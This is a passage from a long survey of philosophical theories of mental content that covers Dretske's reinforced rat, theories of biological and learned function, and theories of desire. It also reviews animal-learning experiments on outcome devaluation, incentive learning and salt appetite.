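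How long Swampman would remain without a mind depends on the theory. Millikan and Neander think that learning can't supply content to a creature with no evolutionary history, since his learning would itself be only an imitation. If learning is enough, he might start to acquire beliefs on his first day. Schroeder points out that they would come piecemeal. If Swampman trips, his brain may recruit some state that helps him watch his step, and this state would acquire content while the parts of his brain that produce speech still had none. If nothing much happens to him, he might spend hours or days without a mind. If hunger in ordinary animals is a desire for food because evolution shaped it to get them fed, Swampman's hunger wouldn't be a desire for food at first, but it might become one after he has eaten.

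On Lalor's account, Swampman could acquire a mind almost at once. Suppose he materialises with his hand about to shoo away a fly. He soon stops if there is no fly, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. By then, Lalor argues, the match between his state and a real fly explains why the state is still there, and so the state is about the fly. But it isn't clear that anything here has selected the state rather than just sustained it. Selection usually requires alternatives, and the fly can sustain this state even if the state is no better than any alternative.

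Schroeder would prefer a theory in which functions don't depend on history. Someone who uses a salt shaker to show how a bicycle crashed gives it a function while he is moving it, whatever its maker intended. Perhaps some mechanisms in the brain similarly give other states functions now by keeping them matched to the world. The girl with the lucky cortex and Swampman could then have beliefs from the start. Schroeder offers this as a direction for research. Such a theory would still have to describe the controlling mechanisms without assuming that they already have goals.

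### Hofmann and Schulte's verdict

More than twenty years after Baker's objection, Frank Hofmann and Peter Schulte argued in *The structuring causes of behavior* (2014) that Dretske had not saved mental causation. Their argument has three steps.

They argue first that if meanings are to be structuring causes, Dretske has to divide them much more finely than anyone ordinarily would. The rat that learned to press a lever and then to pull a chain shows how this might happen. If C's meaning is whatever explains its control of a particular movement, C has one meaning for the lever and another for the chain, although both concern the same light. Their second argument, which resembles Baker's and Ludwig's objection, is that even meanings this fine don't explain C's control of movement, because what C indicated is a better candidate.

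The third step denies that indication is the structuring cause either. The rat in the earlier example made forty presses, twenty of them in the light, while a fan ran half the time. Food strengthens whatever was active when it came. So if the fan had by chance run during exactly the twenty presses that brought food, the state that registers the fan would have gained as much control of the paw as C did, even though it didn't indicate the light. Hofmann and Schulte conclude that the real structuring causes are facts about what actually occurred together, such as C and the light, and not the fact that C indicated the light.

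They are right about what acts on the nerve cells, but Dretske can reply that C was active at the right times because it indicated the light, and that a cause of a cause is ordinarily a cause too. The chance that the fan would match the light at all forty presses is one in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. This reply saves a role for what C indicated during training, but not for the function, which C acquired only as a result.

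## 1990 to 2018: which function, and so which content, learning gives a state

Even if C's function came too late to explain the rat's training, it might still determine what C is about. An occurrence of C in the dark is an error only if C's function is to indicate the light. A theory that derives content from learned functions therefore has to explain why reinforcement gives a state any function, and which one.

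Butlin points out that a glacier interacts with its surroundings, but no standard makes what it does right or wrong, whereas a heart can do its job well or badly. The usual explanation is that people have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, and nothing like this is true of glaciers. But a heart doesn't want anything, so something can have a function without having a goal.

### Why a history confers a function

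The American philosopher Larry Wright put the idea into a short formula in 1973. X has the function of doing Z when:

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Noses help people breathe and also hold up glasses, but people have noses only because noses help with breathing. Wright's formula doesn't specify what kind of process makes the "because" true, so it fits learning as well as evolution. Food results from the rat's pressing, and the rat presses because pressing brings food. Godfrey-Smith (1993) argued in *Functions* that much of the later literature refined Wright's idea, even when the writers didn't see their work that way.

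Wright's formula needed refining, as a counterexample in Christopher Boorse's *Wright on functions* (1976) shows. A scientist notices that a hose is leaking poisonous gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The break in the hose releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. By Wright's formula, releasing gas is the function of the break, which is absurd.

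Ruth Millikan ruled out such cases in 1984 by requiring both copying and selection. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, explains that one thing copies another, in her sense, if it has certain features because the other had them. A photocopy would have had different marks on it if the original had. A child's left arm is not a copy of her parents' left arms, because she would still have been born with one if both parents had lost theirs. But her genes are copies of theirs, and her arm and heart count as products of copied genes. On Millikan's definition, a heart has the function of pumping blood because three things are true:

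- Earlier hearts pumped blood.
- Hearts with this structure pumped blood more often than things without it, partly because the structure makes pumping possible.
- This correlation helps to explain why the present heart exists.

The break in the hose is not a copy of anything, so it has no function.

It is less clear whether a lever press is a copy. Millikan thought that a trained animal copies its earlier successful behaviour. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds it more natural to say that the animal keeps one tendency and loses others. He also argues that the question shouldn't matter, because connections between nerve cells compete without reproducing. When experimenters covered one eye of a newborn kitten, most cells in its visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. Covering both eyes did not have this effect, so disuse alone couldn't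 explain the change. Connections from the open eye had displaced those from the covered eye. Garson therefore defines a trait's function as whatever it did that led to its being copied more, or lasting longer, than its rivals in a population.

An obvious objection is that hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, yet hardness isn't their function. Garson replies that the rocks don't form a population, since one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. Karen Neander then asked him about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. He answers that each rock affects only a few neighbours, while members of a true population affect many others. Roloff thinks nobody has yet found a notion of population that rules out such cases, and Garson returned to the problem in *Functions and Populations* (2024). The problem is less serious for the rat because it can't press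 a lever and groom itself at the same moment, so whatever strengthens pressing takes time away from grooming.

Millikan gives the products of learning a function in another way. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of yellow that no chameleon has ever turned before. The new colour still has the function of hiding the animal, because an evolved mechanism produced it for that purpose. She calls this a derived function. The rat's new habit could get its function in the same way, from an evolved ability to learn. *In Defense of Proper Functions* notes that a device may be unable to perform its derived function if the mechanism made the device under abnormal conditions.

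The two accounts agree about ordinary learning, but Garson and Papineau (2019) argue in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that they differ over addictive drugs. Evolution gave animals an ability to learn what brings food, water and the like. Cocaine acts directly on the brain's reward signal, and so strengthens behaviour that brings none of these. Garson and Papineau still find it natural to say that the addict's new habits have the function of getting cocaine, though a philosopher who thinks that functions must benefit the organism will not. If they are right, learning can confer functions that evolution did not prepare for, which would also explain how Olds and Milner's rats could acquire a desire for electric current.

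Garson and Papineau treat classical conditioning differently. When a dog learns to link a bell with food, none of the new link's effects explains why it survives, so they appeal to derived functions. The same goes for the sea slugs that Lockery and Stich used to support Dretske.

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), also counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, alongside natural selection and an outcome's contribution to the animal's own survival. But he requires the system to produce the outcome robustly, in varied circumstances and in response to varied inputs. This requirement answers part of Charles Taylor's complaint that reinforcement seems to make animals better at reaching something rather than at repeating a movement. Macfarlane's rats reached the food by swimming and then by running, so reaching the food is a better candidate for a function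 than either set of movements.

Dretske relied on the notion of function without defining it. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle objected that what he seemed to mean by it doesn't fit the findings on operant conditioning. Skinner's bowing pigeons show how his notion and the findings could conflict. The states that make a bird bow did not gain control by indicating when bowing would bring food, because bowing never brought any. On Garson's definition the bowing has no function either, since none of its effects kept it going. That is probably right, but it means that being strengthened by food doesn't give a behaviour a function unless the behaviour's own effects are responsible for the strengthening.

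Hardcastle thought Dretske could repair his notion by looking at how learning changes the brain. But she concluded that we can explain behaviour using only the conditions in the world that accompany activity in a circuit and the movement those conditions trigger. She added that the animal's goals sometimes determine which conditions these are. A theory of desire that appeals to these goals assumes what it was meant to explain.

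### Light, switch or food?

Suppose that training does give C a function. Stich asked how we are to tell which. In his version of the box, the experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and also closes switch B. Switch B connects the lever to the food dispenser. So whenever C occurs, all of these are true:

- The light is on.
- Switch A is closed.
- Switch B is closed.
- Pressing the lever will bring a piece of Rat Chow.
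- Pressing the lever will bring food.

C also indicates that the laboratory has electricity, but Stich was happy to say that indicating this isn't its function. He had no idea how to choose among the other things C indicates. Dretske's own explanation of the training gives no basis for choosing either. C gained control of the paw because it was correlated with the light, the light was correlated with switch B, and switch B made the lever work. If any one of these links had been missing, the training would have failed.

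Stich thought the trouble would arise without the artificial set-up too. His other example is a dog, Fido, and his owner, Clyde. When Clyde is drunk, he fumbles with the door lock and beats Fido, who has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. The state that sends Fido there indicates a noise, a fumbling owner, a drunk owner and an owner in a nasty mood. It also indicates that Clyde will beat him unless he hides.

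Even what a state indicates can be unclear. A bird might learn, like Dretske's blue jay, to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. The viceroy looks much the same but, in Stich's example, tastes fine. (Biologists have since found that viceroys can taste bad too, but the example works with any harmless mimic.) Where there are no viceroys, the state that makes the bird turn away indicates a monarch, but where viceroys are common, it indicates only that the butterfly is a monarch or a viceroy. In some region, viceroys might be absent in the west and become steadily more common towards the east. Stich saw no principled point along the way at which the bird's state stops indicating monarchs. So when a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, we can't say whether it has made a mistake.

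On Dretske's strict definition, C indicates F only if F is certain given C and the background conditions, which include the bird's habitat. A single viceroy in that habitat is therefore enough to stop the bird's state from indicating monarchs. If the nearest viceroy is five miles away, the state indicates monarchs within a four-mile radius but not within a six-mile one. The bird's training doesn't determine how far its habitat extends.

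Other philosophers have looked for a better rule in how the brain produces and uses a state. Garson and Papineau describe a rat that has just arrived in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One connection in its brain makes it eat when it sees red, and another makes it eat when it sees blue. Eating red things brings a reward, so the first connection survives and the second disappears. For Neander, activity in the surviving connection means that something red is there, because that is what the rat's senses respond to. For Millikan, it means that something edible is there, because eating fulfils its function only if the thing is edible. Philosophers call the parts of an animal that act on a state the state's consumers, and Millikan thinks a state's content is determined by what its consumers need in order to work.

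Both rules can be applied to Stich's cases, with different results:

| What happens | Neander's rule | Millikan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on but switch B is broken | The rat's state is right, since the light is on | The state is wrong, since pressing will not bring food |
| Clyde is sober but the lock is stiff | Fido's state is right about the noise | The state is a false alarm |
| The bird avoids a harmless viceroy | The state is right about the wing pattern | The state is wrong, since the butterfly would have tasted fine |

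Millikan's rule handles the butterflies better because it gives the same answer across the whole territory. Turning away helps the bird only when the butterfly is disgusting, however many viceroys live nearby. Neander's rule can also avoid the gradient if the state is about a wing pattern, but it has another problem. The light causes an image on the rat's retina, and that image causes C. If C's function is to respond to the light, responding to the image seems to be its function too. Neander proposed a way to favour the more distant cause, but Peter Schulte has criticised it. Garson and Papineau prefer Millikan's rule partly because of this problem.

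But what the consumers need depends on what counts as success. Suppose the pellet is poisoned. The rat's state was right if pressing is for getting food, but wrong if pressing is for getting nourished. So we have to settle what the rat wants before we can use Millikan's rule to choose among the candidates for its belief.

### What ends a desire and what rewards it

A hungry rat that presses a lever for pellets might want pellets, food of any kind, a certain taste or an end to its hunger. In 1991 Jamie Whyte proposed a rule meant to settle such cases without assuming that the animal wants anything in particular. Under this rule, a basic desire is for whatever result both ends the desire and makes the action that produced that result more likely the next time the desire occurs.

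Russell's theory had only the first half of this rule. Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple, and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, then by this theory he had wanted the punch. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, notes that Russell had earlier used essentially the same argument against William James. Whyte's second half rules out the punch, because although it ends the desire, it doesn't make anyone more likely to repeat what led to it.

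But other cases go wrong:

| Event | Does it end the desire? | Does it strengthen the action? | Is it what the person wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating chocolate when one wants chocolate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drinking sour milk when hungry | Yes | No | No |
| Eating one salted peanut when one wants peanuts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eating imitation chocolate without noticing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Having wanted cherries slipped into one's bag unseen | No | No | Yes |

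The peanut example comes from Papineau's *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993), which uses it to argue against the idea that getting what one desires always quenches the desire. The standard rat experiment raises the same problem, because one pellet strengthens pressing but leaves the rat hungry enough to press again. Taken literally, Whyte's rule implies that the rat doesn't want a pellet and may want the whole meal. Whyte could reply that each pellet reduces hunger a little, but the same would be true of the taste and of the food's arrival in the stomach.

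Whyte knew about the cherries and the imitations, and replied that a desire is for whatever would, under normal conditions, both end it and strengthen the behaviour. Conditions are normal, he said, when improving the person's senses would make no difference. With sharper senses, she would notice the cherries in her bag and would not be fooled by fakes. Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that we need to know what someone wants before we can say what counts as an improvement. Whyte might say that an improvement is any increase in the ability to tell things apart. But someone who could taste tiny differences in acidity might become fussy and stop liking most cherries, and her reactions would then show what she had come to want rather than what she wanted before.

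Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, suggests that Whyte started with the wrong desires. Success semantics is the name for theories like Whyte's, on which a belief's content is whatever would make the actions it causes succeed. Shojaeenejad starts with desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. Imitation chocolate is then no longer a counterexample, because it satisfies this desire as well as real chocolate does. The case of something being slipped into someone's bag is no longer a counterexample either, because that can't be done with a taste.

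Shojaeenejad's proposal suggests that the rat desires the taste, or an end to the feeling of hunger, or both. This is attractive because taste and nourishment can reinforce separately. But it is doubtful that every reinforcer is an experience. In Garvin Holman's experiment, rats came to prefer a flavour that was paired with an infusion into the stomach. They may have felt the infusion, or it may have changed their preference without their feeling anything. If they felt nothing, something other than an experience reinforced their choice, and the proposal would need a further way to identify which reinforcers are objects of desire.

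### Papineau on desires and beliefs

Chandler objects to Whyte's three steps on the grounds that one belief can serve many desires. This shows that Whyte can't assign contents one step at a time. But Papineau faced a similar difficulty, about actions that depend on several beliefs at once, and proposed treating the requirements like simultaneous equations. Whyte could likewise look for an assignment of contents to every belief and desire on which true beliefs always lead to satisfied desires.

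This approach may allow too many solutions. Papineau compares it to solving one equation with two unknowns. Suppose we take all of Nora's beliefs and desires about cherries to be about olives, and the other way round. On this reading, she goes to the fridge because she wants olives and believes it contains them. If that belief is true, going to the fridge will get her olives. So true beliefs still lead to satisfied desires, even though every content is wrong. Something besides the link between truth and success has to show that Nora wants cherries.

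Whyte used reinforcement for this, whereas Papineau uses selection, which can take place within one animal's life. On Papineau's view, a desire is for the result that led to its being selected. Beliefs have no results of their own, and their function is to help satisfy whatever desires they act with. A belief's truth condition is therefore the circumstance in which actions based on it will satisfy those desires. Dretske, by contrast, holds that C gets its content from what it indicated, independently of what the rat wants.

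Natural selection can also favour false beliefs. Papineau imagines that evolution has made people believe they won't get hurt in battle, so that they don't flinch. If a belief were true whenever selection favours having it, this one would be true even when they did get hurt. Papineau answers that stopping people from flinching is a special purpose, which bypasses the belief's normal purpose of helping to satisfy desires. In his example, Cuthbert Coward would rather stay unhurt than win. If Cuthbert goes into battle because of this belief and gets wounded, the belief has helped his genes without satisfying his desire. Reinforcement could do something similar. If friends admire a boy's groundless confidence in his singing, their admiration may sustain the belief without making it true.

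Papineau raises two objections to theories that rely on reinforcement instead. One is that people often get what they want without acquiring any taste for the means. He has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, and still has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. This isn't quite fair to Whyte, whose rule requires only that Papineau be more likely to go to the shop when he wants chocolate. A related case is more serious. Someone who already knows that the shop sells chocolate, and always goes there, may be no more likely to go after the hundredth bar than after the ninety-ninth, even though the hundredth bar still satisfies her desire.

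The other objection is that reinforcement is a relatively primitive way of choosing what to do. Humans can notice that X leads to G and do X for that reason, without needing success to reinforce X first. Papineau would therefore look at the results that desires are supposed to produce when they combine with beliefs in deliberate choice. This account fits people better than rats, unless rats also choose in a similar way.

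For his own theory, Papineau has to say which result in a long chain is the object of a desire. Eating chocolate leads to a taste, then to calories and, in the past at least, to more surviving children. Natural selection favoured the appetite because of the children, so by his definition the desire might seem to be for them. Papineau replies that evolution gave us short-term goals because working out how best to spread one's genes would be too hard. As evidence, he notes that people go on eating chocolate when they know it only makes them fat.

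That is good evidence that they don't want chocolate for the sake of having children. But the evidence comes from what people do when they learn that they can get one result without the other, not from the history that produced the desire. That history would have been the same if their ancestors had wanted children and correctly believed that sweet food would help them have some.

### What training can and cannot separate

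The rat's history does rule out some contents. The fan in the earlier example ran regardless of the light, so the state that controls the trained rat's paw doesn't mean that the fan is on. An experimenter can rule out more contents by varying the training conditions. For example, if the light sometimes comes on while switch B is open, the rat can learn to rely on some other sign of whether switch B is closed.

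But these extra trials train the rat further, so they may change what its state is about, and they don't show what it was about before. To learn about a rat that has earned only Rat Chow, an experimenter can give other foods to rats just like it and see whether those foods reinforce too. If any food would have worked, "food" describes the reinforcer better than "Rat Chow" does, even though all the food in the rat's own training was Rat Chow. This answer depends on how the rat is built and on what would have happened with other foods, as well as on the rat's history.

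More than one candidate can pass such a test. The results of Beeler and colleagues suggest that a sweet pellet probably strengthened pressing through both its taste and its calories. The rat's history is equally compatible with its wanting the taste, the calories, either one, or both together.

Choosing between links in one causal chain is even harder. The pellet produces the taste, and the taste helps to produce the reward signal that strengthens pressing. If we look for what is enough by itself to strengthen pressing, we pick the reward signal, since triggering it directly would also work. If we ask what the system evolved to get, the answer is nourishment or offspring. Garson and Papineau accept that even ordinary learning involves two selection processes. One favours behaviour that brings biological rewards, and the other favours behaviour that sets off the signal. The two normally favour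 the same behaviour, and only a drug or something like it reveals the difference. There is therefore a case for giving an ordinary lever press both functions, and we can't work out which of them gives the rat its goal by counting pellets.

Experience can refine a state without rewards such as food or drugs. Garson and Papineau borrow from Millikan the idea that we also test our concepts by checking whether they lead to contradictions. Suppose someone has a single concept for candyfloss and fibreglass insulation, which look alike. He eats some candyfloss and concludes that the stuff is sweet. Later he tastes the insulation and concludes that the stuff isn't sweet. He now has a reason to split the concept in two. This selection by consistency can produce distinctions that he didn't learn from rewards. It requires several judgements that can conflict, which Dretske's rat doesn't need in order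 to press a lever.

No possible training could give a state certain contents. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so an experimenter could never reward an animal for responding to three-sided figures without also rewarding it for responding to three-angled ones. Similarly, nobody could have rewarded Oedipus for approaching Jocasta without rewarding him for approaching his mother. If he wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, the difference must lie in how he thought of her and in the other beliefs he connected with each way of thinking of her.

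## 1990 to 2023: what rats do when an outcome loses or gains value

A rat's training may not show whether it wants the pellet, the taste or the calories. An experimenter can find out more by changing the outcome's value after training and watching what the rat does. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that such tests matter because an animal's behaviour is intentional action only if it depends on a belief that the behaviour causes some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) adds that people readily see purposes, even in sunflowers that turn towards the light, so researchers have to specify what evidence would count against a purpose.

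Going straight for food can fail the test. A pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal comes before food will peck at the signal. In a case Heyes and Dickinson describe, pecking then began to cancel the food, and the bird gradually stopped. Food followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through two full cycles in forty trials. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that animals in such experiments might get food often enough to go on believing that approaching it works. But that belief should weaken when food comes without any pecking, which is exactly when the pigeon started to peck again.

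### Making the food nauseating

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether a rat's lever pressing depends on a desire for what it produces. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and also received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then used illness to make the experimental group averse to the food they had earned and the control group averse to the free food. When the rats got the lever back, no food came, and the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

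If reinforcement had only linked the sight of the lever to pressing, the groups should have pressed equally. Food had strengthened the link in both groups, and the illness would not have weakened it, because it followed eating, not pressing. Pressing produced nothing during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that it led to something nasty. The groups differed only in whether the food they used to get by pressing was the one that had made them ill. To respond to that difference, a rat needs an internal state that registers which food comes from pressing.

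In the second of the two experiments, the foods alternated within each session, so both groups had eaten both foods in the same box. A dislike of the box where they had eaten the nauseating food would therefore not explain the difference between the groups. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe further evidence from Robert Rescorla. He trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for a sugar solution. After he paired one of these foods with illness, the rats less often performed the action that had produced that food.

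This helps with the content form of the circularity worry. Pellets and sugar solution are both food, and both had reinforced the rats' behaviour, yet the rats did not treat them as interchangeable. A rat that stops working for sugar after an illness is still hungry, and the sugar would still nourish it. So it wasn't working for calories alone, unless its new distaste outweighs its desire for calories. The test can't separate wanting the sugar from wanting its taste, because the illness reduces the value of both.

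Researchers still use a gentler form of the test. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, mice ate freely for an hour, then had five minutes with a lever that no longer delivered pellets. On one day they ate the pellets they had been working for, and on another day they ate ordinary grain. The mice were full both times, so a general loss of appetite would not explain why a mouse pressed less after eating the pellets.

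### Habits and Dretske's rat

With enough practice, rats can keep pressing a lever even after the outcome loses its value. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had earned it with 100 presses, but not in rats that had earned it with 500. Overtrained rats can keep pressing even if they have tasted the food again since it was paired with illness. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, because the situation triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value.

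Factors other than the amount of practice also matter. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that a change in hunger could still affect rats' lever pressing after extended training if the rats had eaten enough of the pellets while full. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining had failed.

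Dretske's rat presses because the light produces C and because it is hungry, which is D. It has no state that registers what pressing produces. If an experimenter made the pellets nauseating, the light would still produce C and the rat would still be hungry, so it should press as before. An overtrained rat does this, but a moderately trained rat presses less, so the moderately trained rat must have some state that Dretske's account leaves out. This is uncomfortable for Dretske because the more often food reinforces the pressing, the more the rat resembles his model and the less reason Heyes and Dickinson would see to credit it with a belief and a desire.

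He could reply that C is still a belief about the light. The devaluation tests don't count against this, because Heyes and Dickinson required a different belief, one about the effect of pressing.

His account of desire needs more revision. Suppose D is receptivity to one particular food rather than hunger in general. Illness would end that receptivity, because the food would no longer strengthen pressing. If the receptivity had been helping to cause the pressing, its loss would explain why the rat presses less, and the rat would not need to represent the food at all. Dickinson's later experiments with Bernard Balleine make this defence hard to maintain.

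### Learning what a food is worth

In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats in a single session to press a lever for a sugar solution and then made them ill, after which the sugar could no longer reinforce. When the rats next had the lever, without any sugar, only those that had tasted the sugar again since the illness pressed less. The others pressed as much as rats that had fallen ill too long after the session to associate the illness with the sugar. So the rats could lose their receptivity to sugar and still press for it, which means that receptivity wasn't what kept them pressing.

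Balleine reported a similar result with hunger in 1992. He trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then let half of them eat freely before a test in which pressing produced no pellets. On Hull's theory, in which drive multiplies habit, the full rats should have immediately pressed less. They pressed as much as the hungry rats, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Similarly, rats that had learned to press while full didn't press more when hungry unless they had eaten that food while hungry.

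Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, repeated the experiment with thirst. They first let 32 rats drink a flavoured solution, half of them while thirsty and half after free access to water. All the rats then learned to press for the solution while thirsty. In the test, pressing produced nothing, and only half the rats were thirsty.

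| State in which the rat had drunk the solution before training | State in the test | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The 107% is not reliably higher than the thirsty rats' figures, but it is certainly no lower. Quenching the rats' thirst reduced their pressing only if they already knew what the solution was like when they weren't thirsty. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found the same pattern when rats became thirstier after training.

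Dickinson and his colleagues call this process incentive learning. In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine argued that an animal has to learn what a food is worth in a given bodily state by eating it in that state, and that hunger doesn't directly determine how much the animal values a goal. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *An Interface Problem*, they say that this learning leaves goal-directed actions "liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation".

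This is another problem for Dretske's theory, which makes hunger one of the causes of pressing. The imaginary rat in the earlier illustration had earned pellets both when hungry and when full, so it would have had the experience needed to stop pressing when full. A rat trained only while hungry would probably keep pressing for a while after a large meal, even though D was gone.

Incentive learning can also mislead anyone who applies Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. In the late 1980s, Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to work for both sugar solution and dry pellets, then made them thirsty. The rats worked harder for the solution only if they had previously consumed both foods while thirsty. As Heyes and Dickinson point out, a researcher who didn't know this might conclude that rats without that experience weren't acting on a desire.

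In this case, experimenters could test whether missing experience explained the negative result by giving the rats that experience, and the rats' behaviour changed. Without such a test, defenders of animal desires might blame every negative result on missing experience.

Rats change some of their actions without tasting the outcome again. In Balleine's experiment, rats that had been trained while hungry and then fed kept pressing the lever but didn't open the flap to the food tray. Balleine and colleagues later trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar solution. Half fell ill immediately afterwards and half six hours later. The next day, without any sugar, both groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second less often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness made rats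 perform the first action less often but had no effect on the second.

So an action that comes right before the food can change at once, while an earlier one changes only after the rat tastes the food again. This may explain why Rescorla's rats changed their behaviour without tasting the food again. His food tray had no flap, so pressing or pulling was the last thing they had to do before reaching the food.

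Dickinson has described something similar in himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he got close to the stalls.

### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that a new bodily need can change how rats treat a signal before they have learned anything about the need. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a solution about three times as salty as seawater ran into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. Pressing the lever made no difference. A second lever signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. The 12 rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed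 pressed against the opposite wall.

After at least fifty pairings of lever and salt, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt. The next day they presented the levers without any solutions. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it, gripped it and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and treated the other two levers as before. None had tasted the solution since the injections. After the rats recovered, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted anything so salty since the day of the test.

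Robinson and Berridge were arguing against the view that a signal attracts an animal only because good things have followed it. These rats had experienced only unpleasant things after the salt lever. The result fits earlier ones recounted in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), in which rats short of salt drank a sour or bitter liquid that they had previously tasted mixed with salt, even when it no longer contained any. *Context-driven Salt Seeking Test (Rats)* (2018) describes a version in which a place is the signal. Responses to food signals can also change quickly. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that after rats had eaten their fill, a signal for food triggered less dopamine release in their brains, without any new pairing of the signal with the food.

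Robinson and Berridge describe the change with an equation. Leaving out events further in the future, it says:

attraction of the signal now = learned value + log κ

Here κ stands for the effect of the current bodily state. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If a salt shortage raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3, and the lever's attraction becomes about +1.

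The equation doesn't explain why only the salt lever became attractive. If κ rose for every signal, the third lever should have become attractive too. Robinson and Berridge propose that the salt lever brought back a memory of the salty taste, which the rat's brain then re-evaluated.

*Reward Bases* (2024) proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights each value by the body's present needs. A shortage of salt could then change the weight on salt without changing the weight on sugar. This would explain the rats' behavior with the salt lever, but if the same calculation governed all lever pressing, Balleine's rats should not have needed to eat the pellets in their new state before their lever pressing changed.

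### Why one lever changed at once and the other did not

The salt experiment and Balleine's differ in several ways at once:

| | Balleine's lever | Robinson and Berridge's salt lever |
|---|---|---|
| How the outcome came about | The rat earned it by pressing | It followed the lever's appearance, whatever the rat did |
| What came between lever and outcome | Going to the tray and opening a flap | Nothing, since the solution ran into the mouth |
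| What changed after training | Hunger | Need for salt |
| What the experimenters measured | How often the rat pressed | Whether the rat approached, sniffed and nibbled the lever |

Salt looks like a direct exception to incentive learning. In 1968 E. E. Krieckhaus and G. Wolf found that rats that had pressed a lever for salt water pressed it more as soon as they were short of salt, without having tasted salt water in that state. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes salt as the only food known to act as a punishment or as a reinforcer depending on the animal's bodily state, so it may be a special case.

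In a study Dickinson and a colleague reported in 1983, rats received both salt water and plain water in the same box. Some pressed for the salt water and got the plain water free, while others pressed for the plain water and got the salt water free. When short of salt, the two groups pressed about equally. So the rats seem to have pressed more because they were in a place where they had tasted salt, not because they thought pressing would produce it. Robinson and Berridge also cite evidence that rats choosing actions by their remembered results have to taste salt again before they value it more. The use of salt is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

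Robinson and Berridge think the important difference is the presence of a distinctive signal. A rat that sees the salt lever recalls the taste, and its brain works out what the taste is worth now, whereas a rat deciding whether to press for food relies on its memory of how good the food was. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, develop the general idea that animals can respond to a signal either by using a value stored from past experience or by working out a new one from what they expect to happen. But the devaluation test suggests that a rat pressing for pellets also expects pellets, so it is not obvious why its brain doesn't work out what they are worth now.

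The researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed an explanation in which the parts of the brain that learn make a general prediction about how good things will be, along with many specific predictions, such as that salt is about to reach the mouth. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to the specific predictions according to the body's needs, so expecting salt is unpleasant for a rat with plenty of salt but pleasant for one that lacks it. The specific predictions fade quickly when an outcome is several seconds and several steps away, but the general prediction reaches further. When Balleine's rat decides whether to press, it therefore relies mostly on the general prediction, which it learned while hungry.

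This fits the results with two actions in sequence and Dickinson's walk to the watermelon stalls. The evidence is still indirect. The last action before food is the closest in time, but it also happens where the rat can see and smell the food tray, so the signals there may matter more than the delay. A useful test would be a salt lever that appears well before the salt, with other things for the rat to do in between. Byrnes's theory implies that a sudden need for salt would do much less to make this lever attractive.

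Byrnes accepts that other explanations are possible. The rats in the salt experiment had probably been slightly short of salt at times while eating slightly salty food, and they may have generalised from that. There is evidence of such generalisation with thirst, since rats need no special experience to work harder for very dilute sugar water when thirsty, perhaps because it tastes like the plain water they have drunk all their lives. In January 2026 Byrnes added that more distant thoughts seem to trigger some specific predictions in people. After Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, even the distant thought of eating it might have made him feel sick.

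### Is hunger a desire?

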